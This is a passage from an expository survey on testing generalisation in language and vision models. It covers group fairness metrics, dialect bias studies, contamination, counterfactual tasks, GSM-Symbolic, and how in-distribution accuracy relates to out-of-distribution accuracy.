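Leaving out any combination creates some regularity in the remaining data, so a critic can always blame a failure on a correlation. Blaming the correlation is informative only if it also predicts the errors. A network that had learned the false rule for "jump" would answer "jump twice" with a single JUMP, whereas one that had never learned to use the word in longer commands could make many other errors.

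## When is unfair performance a failure of generalisation?

Errors caused by spurious correlations tend to occur in rare kinds of example. If those examples are texts by or about a particular group, the model performs worse for that group than for others. Bad generalisation is one cause of unfair performance, but a model can also be unfair while generalising well.

### Groups that are rare in training and common in use

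Suppose 95% of a model's training data come from a majority group and 5% from a minority. The model is right on 95% of new inputs from the majority and 55% of new inputs from the minority. On a random split, its average accuracy is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.93

If the minority later makes up half of the users, the average falls to 75% (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.55), even though the model does as well on each group as before.

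Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, call this a subpopulation shift. They treat the data as a mixture of groups:

P_train = Σ_d q_d^train P_d

P_test = Σ_d q_d^test P_d

Here P_d is the distribution of examples from group d, and q_d is the group's share of the data. Every group in the test also occurs in training, but the shares differ between the two.

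Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group for which the model does worst, 55% in this example. It doesn't depend on the groups' shares, so it is useful when nobody knows who will use the model. But it is less precise than the average, because the worst group is often small. With 100 test items from the minority, the standard error is about 5 percentage points.

The shift caused the fall from 93% to 75%, but not the 40-point gap between the groups, which was already there on the random split. Reporting accuracy separately for each group would have revealed it.

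### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a group with 5% of the examples has only a small influence on the result. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss:

min_θ max_g E_{(x,y)∼P_g} [ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

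Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for its loss on one example. The average loss on a mixture of groups can't exceed the loss on the worst group, so if the worst-group loss is low, the average loss stays low however the groups' shares change.

The training algorithm gives each group a weight and repeats three steps.

1. It draws an example from one of the groups and calculates the model's loss on it.
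2. It multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on this example, with a larger adjustment if the group's weight is higher.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, η is 0.5, and the losses are 0.2 for the first group and 1.0 for the second. After one example from each, the weights are about 0.40 and 0.60. The weight of a group with high loss therefore grows until the model improves on that group.

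Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on MultiNLI, where negation words often appear with the label "contradiction". They fine-tuned BERT and divided the examples into six groups, based on which of the three labels an example had and whether it contained a negation word.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, long training | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, long training | 82.0% | 66.4% |
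| Ordinary, stopped early | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| Equal sampling from all groups, best settings | 81.2% | 64.8% |

With long training, group DRO hardly helped. Both models got at least 99% of the training examples right even in their worst group, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. Yet they got only about two thirds of new examples from their worst group right. This is a failure of generalisation in the most basic sense, since the new examples come from the same distribution as that group's training examples. The choice of objective made a large difference only when training stopped early, before the model could fit all the training examples.

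Equal sampling, a form of importance weighting, did slightly worse than ordinary training here. It worked much better on two image datasets, so this result doesn't rule it out in general. Group DRO also requires a group label for every training example, so someone must first decide which groups matter.

### Why "I am a gay man" counted as toxic

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was

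0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

This word raised the probability of toxicity from about 10% to about 58%, so a classifier that reacts to it will do better on a random split than one that ignores it.

The correlation is spurious because the annotators were asked to find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments, and describing oneself as gay is none of these. It is also a fairness problem because the resulting errors fall mainly on people who write about being gay. If a website automatically removes high-scoring comments, these people will find it harder to take part in discussions.

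The harm these errors do depends on how people use the scores. Dixon and colleagues give the example of a website where moderators check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. Harmless comments containing the word "gay" might then be published sooner than others, so the same bias would put other writers at a disadvantage.

To measure the bias, Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 test items by inserting identity terms into sentences such as "I am …" and "I hate all …". Half of the items were toxic, and the identity terms did not predict the label. They then added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages containing the most affected terms to the training data. This reduced the differences between terms in the false positive rate (the share of harmless items that the classifier marks as toxic) by 29%, whereas adding the same number of random passages increased the differences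 by 5%. Performance on ordinary comments barely changed. The added text came from a different source than the comments, which suggests that the classifier mainly lacked harmless examples of these words.

WILDS includes a larger test of this problem based on CivilComments, a collection of about 450,000 comments on online articles. Annotators marked whether each comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female. Pairing each identity with each label, toxic or non-toxic, gives 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. A classifier that marks every mention of Muslims as toxic will score badly on non-toxic comments that mention Muslims, so its worst-group accuracy will be low.

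*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) compared training methods on CivilComments and found that ordinary training had the highest average accuracy but the lowest worst-group accuracy. Researchers still use the dataset, for example in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026). But it groups comments by whom they mention, not by who wrote them, so a good score doesn't show that a classifier treats Muslim and Christian writers alike.

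### Does more data from the group help?

A group's low score, like a low score on long inputs, may mean only that the examples are harder. Koh and colleagues therefore recommend comparing two models on the same test data, one trained on the original distribution and one whose training included data from the test distribution.

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on four datasets, including CivilComments. They fine-tuned a trained classifier on datasets of a fixed size, varying a group's share from 0% to 100%. For some groups, this made no difference to accuracy. The largest effect was a rise of about 14 percentage points over the full range. In a set of chest X-rays, the classifier did equally well on older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any.

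Alloula and colleagues found that groups benefited more from having their own data when the classifier's internal representations of them were very different. When the representations overlapped, data from one group helped the other almost as much as its own data did. Three common explanations failed to predict which groups would benefit: the group's rarity in the original training data, the classifier's poor initial performance on it, and the uneven distribution of its labels.

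The classifiers had been exposed to all the groups before fine-tuning, so "0%" doesn't mean a group was completely new. And three of the four datasets consist of images. Still, the results show that a group can be rare and poorly classified without one causing the other.

### Dialects

Speakers of a dialect may get worse answers from a language model if most of its training text is in the standard language. Tests compare the model's answers to the same question in the standard language and in the dialect, but many of the dialect questions are standard English questions converted by software.

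*EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 12 tasks in African American, Indian, Jamaican, Chicano and Singaporean English. GPT-4o rewrote the standard questions after seeing three examples of each variety. The researchers discarded rewrites that were almost identical to the original. Native speakers gave samples of the rest average ratings of at least 6 out of 7 for meaning, fluency and style.

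The table shows some of DeepSeek-V3's results for African American English (AAE), with and without an instruction to reason in writing.

| Task | Standard | AAE | Standard, with reasoning | AAE, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5% | 60.9% | 90.3% | 84.1% |
| WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 81.7% | 54.8% | 88.4% | 51.6% |
| FOLIO (logic) | 73.6% | 62.3% | 74.2% | 63.6% |
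| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 91.5% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 90.1% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 90.0% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| MBPP (programming) | 85.9% | 85.3% | 74.3% | 86.5% |

Gupta and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that models consistently do worse on dialects. The differences on BoolQ are small, and on MBPP the model did 12 points better in AAE when it reasoned first.

The largest gaps may not come from dialect. On GSM8K without reasoning, the model scored between 59.5% and 60.9% in four of the five varieties, although those four varieties differ greatly. A common cause in the rewrites, or in the way the experimenters ran them, would explain this better than four dialects being equally difficult by coincidence. On WSC, GPT-4o's rewriting may have damaged some items, because a small change in wording can make it unclear what the pronoun refers to.

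In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used fixed grammar rules to convert three sets of questions into six varieties of English. One rule drops forms of "to be", so "She is always studying" becomes "She always studying". They tested Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini on the converted questions. On BoolQ, one of the three sets, accuracy fell by 1.9 to 3.6 percentage points after conversion to African American English (AAE) and by 3.1 to 5.6 points after conversion to Singaporean English.

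The reported losses are much larger, up to 21.6 points, among questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. These figures are misleading because the model's score on those questions starts at 100% by construction and can only fall. Gemma 2B, which had the 21.6-point loss, scored 34.1% on the full set of MMLU questions in both standard and Singaporean English. It must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost, which suggests unstable answers more than a disadvantage for the dialect.

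Pan and colleagues also tried to find out which rules matter most. Three had large effects: dropping "to be" before a noun phrase, using "it" for "there", and replacing "you" with "y'all". Each accounted for at least 45% of the loss on the questions to which it applied. This analysis used the same selected questions, so some of the loss may again be due to instability.

Machine conversion could make the effect of dialect look larger or smaller than it is. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment in which models did worse on AAE written by people than on rule-based conversions. But a clumsy conversion may also cause errors that a real speaker's writing would not. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers compared two conversion methods and often criticised the older one for awkward or incorrect grammar. The problem is worse when a model imitates a type of person. In *Prompt Fairness* (2025), Zhong,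 Teku and Tandon had LLaMA-13B rephrase questions as if a Black woman or a white man were asking. Another model then scored between 60% and 75% depending on the imagined speaker, but the difference may reflect LLaMA's stereotypes more than how anyone writes.

Two studies from 2026 use natural dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 real tweets in African American English (AAE) and versions that crowd workers had written in standard English with the same meaning. Three models rated each text from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. They rated the two versions separately in one condition and side by side in the other.

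The researchers measured the difference with Cohen's d, the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A value of 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. When the models saw the texts separately, they rated the standard versions as more articulate, with d between 0.59 and 0.69. Showing DeepSeek-V3 the texts side by side raised its d values for the 12 traits by 52% on average. The other two models also showed larger differences on most traits, but additional Llama models did not consistently do so. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions the same rating. This reduced the differences for about half of the traits when the model saw the texts separately, and had mixed effects when it saw them side by side.

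The ratings matter for uses such as ranking job applicants, but they don't measure accuracy, because there is no correct score for how intelligent a tweet is. The experiment works like CheckList's invariance tests. The crowd workers may have tidied up spelling or tone, so part of the difference may not be due to dialect.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) tested models on 100 extracts from real conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning identified features of the dialect well (average F1 0.91). But when the models had to continue the conversations, all of them used less of the dialect than the speakers had, and Gemini with reasoning used the least. Recognising a dialect and using it are evidently different skills, and a test of accuracy alone would not measure the second.

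### Stereotypes can be accurate predictions

Hupkes and colleagues also include studies of whether models perpetuate undesirable biases from their training data under the fairness motivation. A model that does so may be generalising very well in distribution. It is pretrained to predict what people write, so if people often describe speakers of a dialect as uneducated, learning this association will help it predict new text from the same source.

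Labels can have the same effect. If annotators are quicker to call a comment toxic when it is in AAE, the labels in a random test split will have the same prejudice. A classifier that has learned it could score 100% in every group. Neither average nor worst-group accuracy would reveal the problem, because both are calculated on the assumption that the labels are correct.

### Equal accuracy is only one idea of fairness

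Suppose a toxicity classifier checks 100 comments from each of two groups. Ten of group A's comments are toxic, and 40 of group B's are. The classifier makes ten mistakes in each group, so its accuracy is 90% in both. In group A, all ten mistakes are harmless comments marked as toxic, which is 11% of that group's harmless comments. In group B, all ten are toxic comments that it missed, so it marks none of that group's harmless comments as toxic. People in group A who write harmless comments have good reason to complain, even though the accuracy is equal.

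Equalised odds is a definition of fairness that captures this complaint. It requires the classifier to mark comments with the same correct label as toxic at the same rate in each group. Demographic parity instead requires it to mark the same share of each group's comments as toxic, whatever their correct labels. In this example, a classifier that made no mistakes would satisfy equalised odds but violate demographic parity, because it would mark 10% of one group's comments as toxic and 40% of the other's.

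Worst-group accuracy differs from the other definitions because it doesn't require equality. A model with accuracies of 90% and 80% on two groups scores higher than one with 75% on both, though the second treats the groups more equally. The choice between these definitions depends on values, so a test of generalisation can't settle it.

### Fair in one place and unfair in another

Even after choosing a definition, a developer can't assume that a fair model will stay fair elsewhere. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs of patients in two US states. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on new patients from the same source and 12.86 percentage points on patients from Colombia.

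In a second case, they trained a model on records from general intensive care units to predict which patients would stay more than three days, then tested it on cardiac units. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, but patients aged 45 to 64 were at a disadvantage in the general units and at an advantage in the cardiac ones. Measuring only the size of the gap would have missed this change.

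Schrouff and colleagues give conditions under which fairness carries over from one setting to another. A gap in demographic parity stays the same if the inputs within each group have the same distribution in both settings. A gap in equalised odds stays the same if this holds among people of the same group with the same correct label. This is because a fixed model's outputs depend only on its inputs, so if the distribution of a group's inputs doesn't change, the distribution of the model's outputs for that group doesn't either.

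A pure subpopulation shift therefore leaves both gaps unchanged if the subpopulations are the groups being compared, because it changes only how many people belong to each group. Fairness can fail in a new place only if something changes within the groups. In the skin study, almost everything within them changed. The Colombian patients were somewhat older, some skin conditions differed in frequency among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed. The same requirements apply to a text classifier that moves from one website to another.

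### Is fairness a branch of OOD evaluation?

The case for treating unfair performance as a failure of generalisation is mostly practical. Worst-group accuracy and group DRO are used for both robustness and fairness, and CivilComments tests both. Some dialect research already uses the language of generalisation. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, define robustness as performance on dialect divided by performance on the standard language. *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms* (2026) examines whether training on text with artificial variations prepares a model for dialects it has not seen. Treating fairness as part of OOD evaluation might also bring fairness more attention, since it motivated only 3% of the studies in the GenBench survey.

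The case against treating unfairness as a failure of generalisation is that many kinds of unfairness involve no distribution shift. The 40-point gap in the first example exists on a random split, and so does the prejudice that a model learns from biased labels. Harm can also depend on how people use the output, as with the two uses of a toxicity score. A developer who looked for unfairness only in OOD tests would miss these cases, and might collect more data from a group for which it makes no difference, as Alloula and colleagues found.

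The case against calling fairness a branch of generalisation is stronger if "branch" means that every fairness problem is a problem of generalisation. OOD experiments are still a good way to find the cause of a particular gap in accuracy between groups. If accuracy for a group rises when its share of the training data increases and the test set stays the same, the training distribution was at least part of the cause. If accuracy doesn't rise, the next things to check are the labels and whether the inputs contain enough information to answer correctly.

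## How can generalisation be tested when the training data are unknown?

A researcher can test whether an error comes from the training data by changing the data and retraining the model. For most leading models, only the developer can do this. Developers rarely publish their training text, so an outsider who gives a model an unusual question can only assume that the question is out of distribution.

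Hupkes and colleagues call a difference between training and test data an assumed shift when researchers don't check that it exists. Some researchers consider the difference too obvious to check, and others have the training data but don't analyse them. Often, researchers have no access to the training data. For example, the BIG-bench test collection includes several tests of generalisation, but the models that researchers ran on it had private training data. Assumed shifts were most common in studies that tested a pretrained model without further training. Hupkes and colleagues see the growing share of such studies as a move in the wrong direction.

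The most obvious danger is contamination, where the training data contain test items or close copies of them, so a model can answer correctly from memory. But an item can be absent from the training data and still be a poor test. For example, a test of whether a model can use "hedgehog" as an object after seeing it only as a subject is invalid if any training sentence describes someone seeing or feeding a hedgehog. A newly written sum of two-digit numbers may also be uncontaminated but very similar to sums in the training data.

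### Invented words

COGS, which tests whether models can turn sentences into logical formulas, has this problem. Its training set uses certain words, such as "hedgehog", in only one role, but a pretrained model has already met those words in every role. Najoung Kim, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky measured the effect in 2022 with the pretrained model T5. In one experiment, they replaced the controlled words with invented strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that the strings did not occur in T5's pretraining corpus. In another, they added new tokens to the model's vocabulary, whose vectors had not been updated in pretraining. They then fine-tuned T5 on the altered COGS data.

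| Controlled words | Whole generalisation test | Controlled words in new roles or patterns | Controlled words in familiar ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83% | 96% | 97% |
| Invented strings (four kinds) | 64–69% | 74–80% | 70–78% |
| New tokens, random vectors | 32% | 37% | 79% |
| New tokens, average of existing vectors | 6% | 7% | 38% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalise. But the last column shows that T5 did no worse with invented strings in new roles than in familiar ones, so the loss of 14 to 19 points on the whole test may come entirely from difficulty with the strings themselves. Pretraining on the real words had raised the score, but not necessarily because T5 had seen them in the combinations that COGS withholds.

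With new tokens, the gap between the last two columns is large, and unfamiliar words alone can't explain it. However, a smaller version of T5 scored 75% on this test without pretraining and 28% with full pretraining. Pretraining apparently made it harder for the network to use a token added afterwards. Adding tokens after pretraining is unusual, and Kim and colleagues don't know what the equivalent would be for a human learner.

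*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) confirms that replacing the words causes a drastic drop in performance for pretrained models but not for models without pretraining. Even so, exposure to the test words is probably not the only benefit of pretraining. *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers* (Orhan, 2021) found that pretraining only on non-English text, or only on computer code, also significantly improved results on SCAN and COGS, although both tests are in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse. Code and non-English web pages contain some English words, but it seems likely that the models also learned something more general about structured sequences.

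### Familiar tasks with altered rules

Researchers can also change a rule that most texts follow, rather than the words. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) call the results counterfactual tasks. In base 9, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. To add 25 and 16, one adds 5 and 6 to get eleven, which is "12" in base 9, writes 2 and carries 1. The answer is 42, whereas in base 10 it would be 41. The procedure is the same in both bases, so a model that has learned it in general should be able to add in either.

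The table gives some of GPT-4's results when it reasoned in writing.

| Task | Altered rule | Usual rule | Altered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% |
| Work out the result of a program | positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% |
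| Locate objects from compass directions | north and south swap places | 98.0% | 71.0% |

Guessing would give 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 had almost no ability left there. Wu and colleagues also asked an easier question about each altered rule to check that the model had understood it. GPT-4 correctly named the next number in base 9 90% of the time, so most of its addition errors can't come from ignoring the instruction.

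How often a rule appears in text evidently affected how well GPT-4 could follow it. The model scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which are further from base 10 than base 9 is but much more common in computing. Base 9 might be harder because its sums have slightly more digits on average than those in base 10, but that does not easily explain the results for the other bases.

Adding 16 solved examples to the prompt partly reversed the failure, raising accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%. A few examples can't teach a model arithmetic from nothing, so GPT-4 must already have had some of the ability. Wu and colleagues therefore describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum, rather than the either-or choice in their title. They note that the training data may also have included the altered rules, in which case a new rule could cause an even larger drop in accuracy.

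GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these scores are weak evidence about current models, but the approach is still in use. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), contrary-to-fact rules lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests how well six newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, work out the long-term consequences of imagined changes to the world. All were far from perfect, and they did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. These questions have no single correct answer and no matching version with the usual rules, so the errors may come from the difficulty of long predictions rather than reliance on familiar facts.

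### New versions of old problems

If a model has memorised a test question, changing the numbers should make the memorised answer useless. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics questions. They turned 100 of its questions into templates in which the names and numbers could vary, and generated 50 versions of each. They then tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions.

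Twenty-one of the 25 models did better on the original questions than on a typical set of new ones, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. The overall drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. Scores also varied from set to set, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that the scores of a pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary like this, and they conclude that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

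*Towards more rigorous evaluations* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) responds to this paper and calls for more careful statistics. To see why, suppose a model gets each question right with probability 0.85, whatever numbers it contains. Its score on 100 questions then has a standard deviation of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points. Among 50 such scores, the best will typically be about 16 points above the worst. (The range is smaller if some templates are much easier than others.) Occasional mistakes are therefore enough to explain a gap of 12 points.

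For many individual models, the drop from the old questions to the new ones is also too small to be statistically significant. That 21 of 25 models moved in the same direction is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 original questions. If those questions had slightly easier numbers than the generated ones, every model would tend to do better on them, contaminated or not. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers in similar ranges, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

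The largest effect came from adding an irrelevant remark. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell by up to 65% on such questions, even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark.

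*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* describes a March 2026 repetition of this experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o. The drop reappeared, but it was far smaller without the questions in which the added remark could reasonably affect the answer. Details in a school exercise usually matter, so a model that uses the remark may be interpreting the question sensibly. This explanation depends on someone's judgement of which remarks are ambiguous, and most people would probably still answer 190 to the kiwi question.

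### Recent texts and searches of the training data

A test written after a model's training ended can't have been in its training data. For example, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis made inference items from Wikipedia text of September 2026 or later. Memorisation can't explain the models' high scores on these items, but new Wikipedia articles are much like old ones, so this is hardly a test of OOD generalisation. The method also requires knowing reliably when training ended, and the test loses its value once later models train on it.

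When developers do publish the training data, researchers can search it for test examples. Boglioni and colleagues wanted to know whether the OLMo2 models, whose training data are open, had been trained on the inference datasets used to test them. Searching that much text was harder than they had expected, because most methods need an enormous index.

They also tried two methods that examine the model instead of its data. One, Min-K%++, measures the probability the model assigns to the least predictable tokens in a text. If even these are unusually probable, the model may have trained on the text. The other gives the model the beginning of a test item and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. Most results were inconclusive, though they suggested that the models had not memorised the test sets outright. Neither method could have detected whether the models had seen the same ideas in different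 words.

A search can also look for combinations instead of whole items. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues study models that match pictures with captions. Such a model has to connect each property with the right object, such as telling a red cup beside a blue plate from a blue cup beside a red plate. On artificial data, accuracy was highest when the models had seen all the pairings in training, and it fell as more of them were new. For three published benchmarks, Peng and colleagues estimated how many pairings were familiar by comparing the test items with COCO, a public set of captioned photographs. This estimates how new each item is, but COCO is only a stand-in for the data used in the later part of training.

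### Small models with known data

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by training a model themselves. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) uses small networks trained from scratch because the data and design of large models are often unknown. Each task gives the network a grid of coloured objects and one or more of 28 operations, such as moving or rotating an object. The network has to produce the resulting grid.

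In one experiment, the training set contained single operations and some pairs, and the test set contained other pairs of the same operations. In another, the test required three operations in a row. Each network had about a million parameters and trained on 100,000 examples. The networks did well on new examples of sequences seen in training but consistently failed on new combinations, and making the networks larger did not help much.

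The shift is certain here because the networks were trained on nothing else. However, the result applies to tiny networks and coloured grids, not to language. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues report that large language models fail in similar ways when given the tasks in a prompt, but for those models the shift is again an assumption.

### Asking for the rule itself

All these methods try to keep something out of the training data. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, withhold nothing, because they argue that a model's pretraining may have included any combination a researcher withholds. They give the model every possible example and ask it to write a program that produces the outputs from the inputs. A good program compresses the examples by capturing how the parts work.

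Their inputs are strings of four letters, and each letter can take two values, which makes 16 strings. The output is a 4 × 4 grid of dots and stars, in which each letter controls four cells. Xu and colleagues convert the program into a table of rules and add up its size:

L = Σ (n + m) + 20E

Here n is the number of letters that a rule depends on, m is the number of cells it fills in, and E is the number of examples that the program gets wrong. Each error adds 20, the size of a complete example (4 letters and 16 cells).

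The best program has one rule for each of the eight letter values. Each rule links one letter to four cells, so L = 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A program that just lists all the examples has L = 16 × 20 = 320. The score converts this range to a scale from 0 to 100:

C = 100 × (320 − L) / (320 − 40)

Values of L below 40 count as 40, and values above 320 count as 320. A program with the eight correct rules and two errors from some other source would have L = 80 and a score of about 86.

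Xu and colleagues varied which cells a letter controlled. The table shows average scores over 30 versions of each layout.

| Model | One row | A 2 × 2 block | One column | Four random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

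The rule is equally simple in all four layouts, because each letter controls a fixed set of four cells. The models found the rule mainly when those cells were next to each other in the text of the prompt. Even when each letter controlled a row, scores usually fell if the letters were not in the same order as the rows.

However, a model may score low either because it failed to find the rule or because it settled for listing the examples, which also reproduces them all. With random cells, o3-mini's programs got almost every example right but were nearly as long as the full list. Converting programs to tables also relies on hand-made conventions, which would be hard to extend to more complicated tasks.

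More seriously, the score doesn't track ordinary generalisation. Xu and colleagues gave four models half of the examples and asked for the outputs of strings they had not shown. With the block layout, DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning was right 87% of the time but scored only 1.9 for its programs. The two measures were not significantly correlated, though four models are few for such a comparison. People can also follow grammatical rules they can't state. The program test can therefore show whether a model can describe a pattern, but it can't replace a test of whether the model can extend one.

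### What solved open problems add

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution cannot be in a model's training data. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

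Contamination in the narrow sense is impossible for this problem, because there was no proof to copy. The result also refutes the broad claim that language models can only repeat solutions from their training data. A computer can check the proof, so the test needs no answer key that might leak later.

But the proof doesn't show which kind of generalisation made it possible. Claude's training data surely included a lot of number theory, so the model may have combined known techniques in a new way, carried a method over from another field, or sustained a longer argument than any it had trained on. It probably did several of these. An experiment on generalisation would compare similar problems that differ in one respect, but no other problem matches the Riemann hypothesis in everything except the combination of techniques required.

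The human contribution is also hard to separate from Claude's. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). One success doesn't establish a success rate either. Measuring that would require a list of open problems chosen in advance and a record of the failures, and even then nobody would know how difficult the unsolved problems were.

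### Is "out of distribution" still a useful term?

If a model was trained on most public text, almost any question a researcher thinks of will arguably resemble something in that text. Wu and colleagues partly accept this. They claim only that base 9 arithmetic is less common in the training data than base 10, not that it is missing, and they treat novelty as a matter of degree. On this view, researchers should measure how familiar an input is instead of labelling it in-distribution or out-of-distribution.

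Others defend the distinction by applying it only to fine-tuning. T5 was not trained to write COGS formulas during pretraining, so using a word in a role withheld from the fine-tuning data is still new for that task. Kim and colleagues reply that this changes the question, because COGS was meant to test whether a learner who understands "X saw Y" can understand "Y saw X" without any evidence about the second form. Pretraining provides plenty of such evidence, so a pretrained model's score measures how well it adapts to a new task.

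Both positions are reasonable because they describe different comparisons. The term is exact when a researcher names the dataset, as in "out of distribution with respect to the fine-tuning data". It is usually a guess when applied to a commercial model without naming a dataset. A more modest description, such as "less common in public text", can be checked against an open corpus.

Private text, such as a hospital's notes or a company's internal code, may also differ from anything on the web in vocabulary, format and subject. An organisation that wants to use a model on such data can compare the data with public text and test the model on a sample, even if it does not know exactly what the model was trained on.

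## Do results on one test predict results on another?

Suppose one model beats another on SCAN but loses to it on COGS. Researchers built both datasets to test compositional generalisation, so either compositional generalisation is more than one ability, or at least one of the datasets also measures something else.

Psychologists have the same problem with personality, which nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on language model benchmarks, describes two of the checks they use. A test's scores should correlate with scores on other tests of similar things (convergent validity) but not with scores on tests of different things (discriminant validity).

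### In-distribution and OOD accuracy

One score often predicts another. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers with many architectures, settings and amounts of data, then tested each one on in-distribution and OOD images. OOD accuracy was usually lower, but in-distribution accuracy predicted it very well. Across 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in-distribution accuracy accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a second set collected in nearly the same way. The relation is a straight line only on a scale stretched near 0% and 100%, where the distance from 50% to 84% is the same as the distance from 84% to 98%.

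In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 language models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles that served as the in-distribution data, and on 15 other datasets. Fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score did about equally well on the other datasets, whatever their architecture. Training methods designed to improve robustness made no noticeable difference.

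Models that answered from a prompt (in-context learners) did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. The best fine-tuned model beat the best in-context learner by more than 10 points on SQuAD but only matched it on the other datasets. The difference is partly a matter of definition, since SQuAD is not really in-distribution for a model that has not trained on it.

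The trend has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found one in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital.

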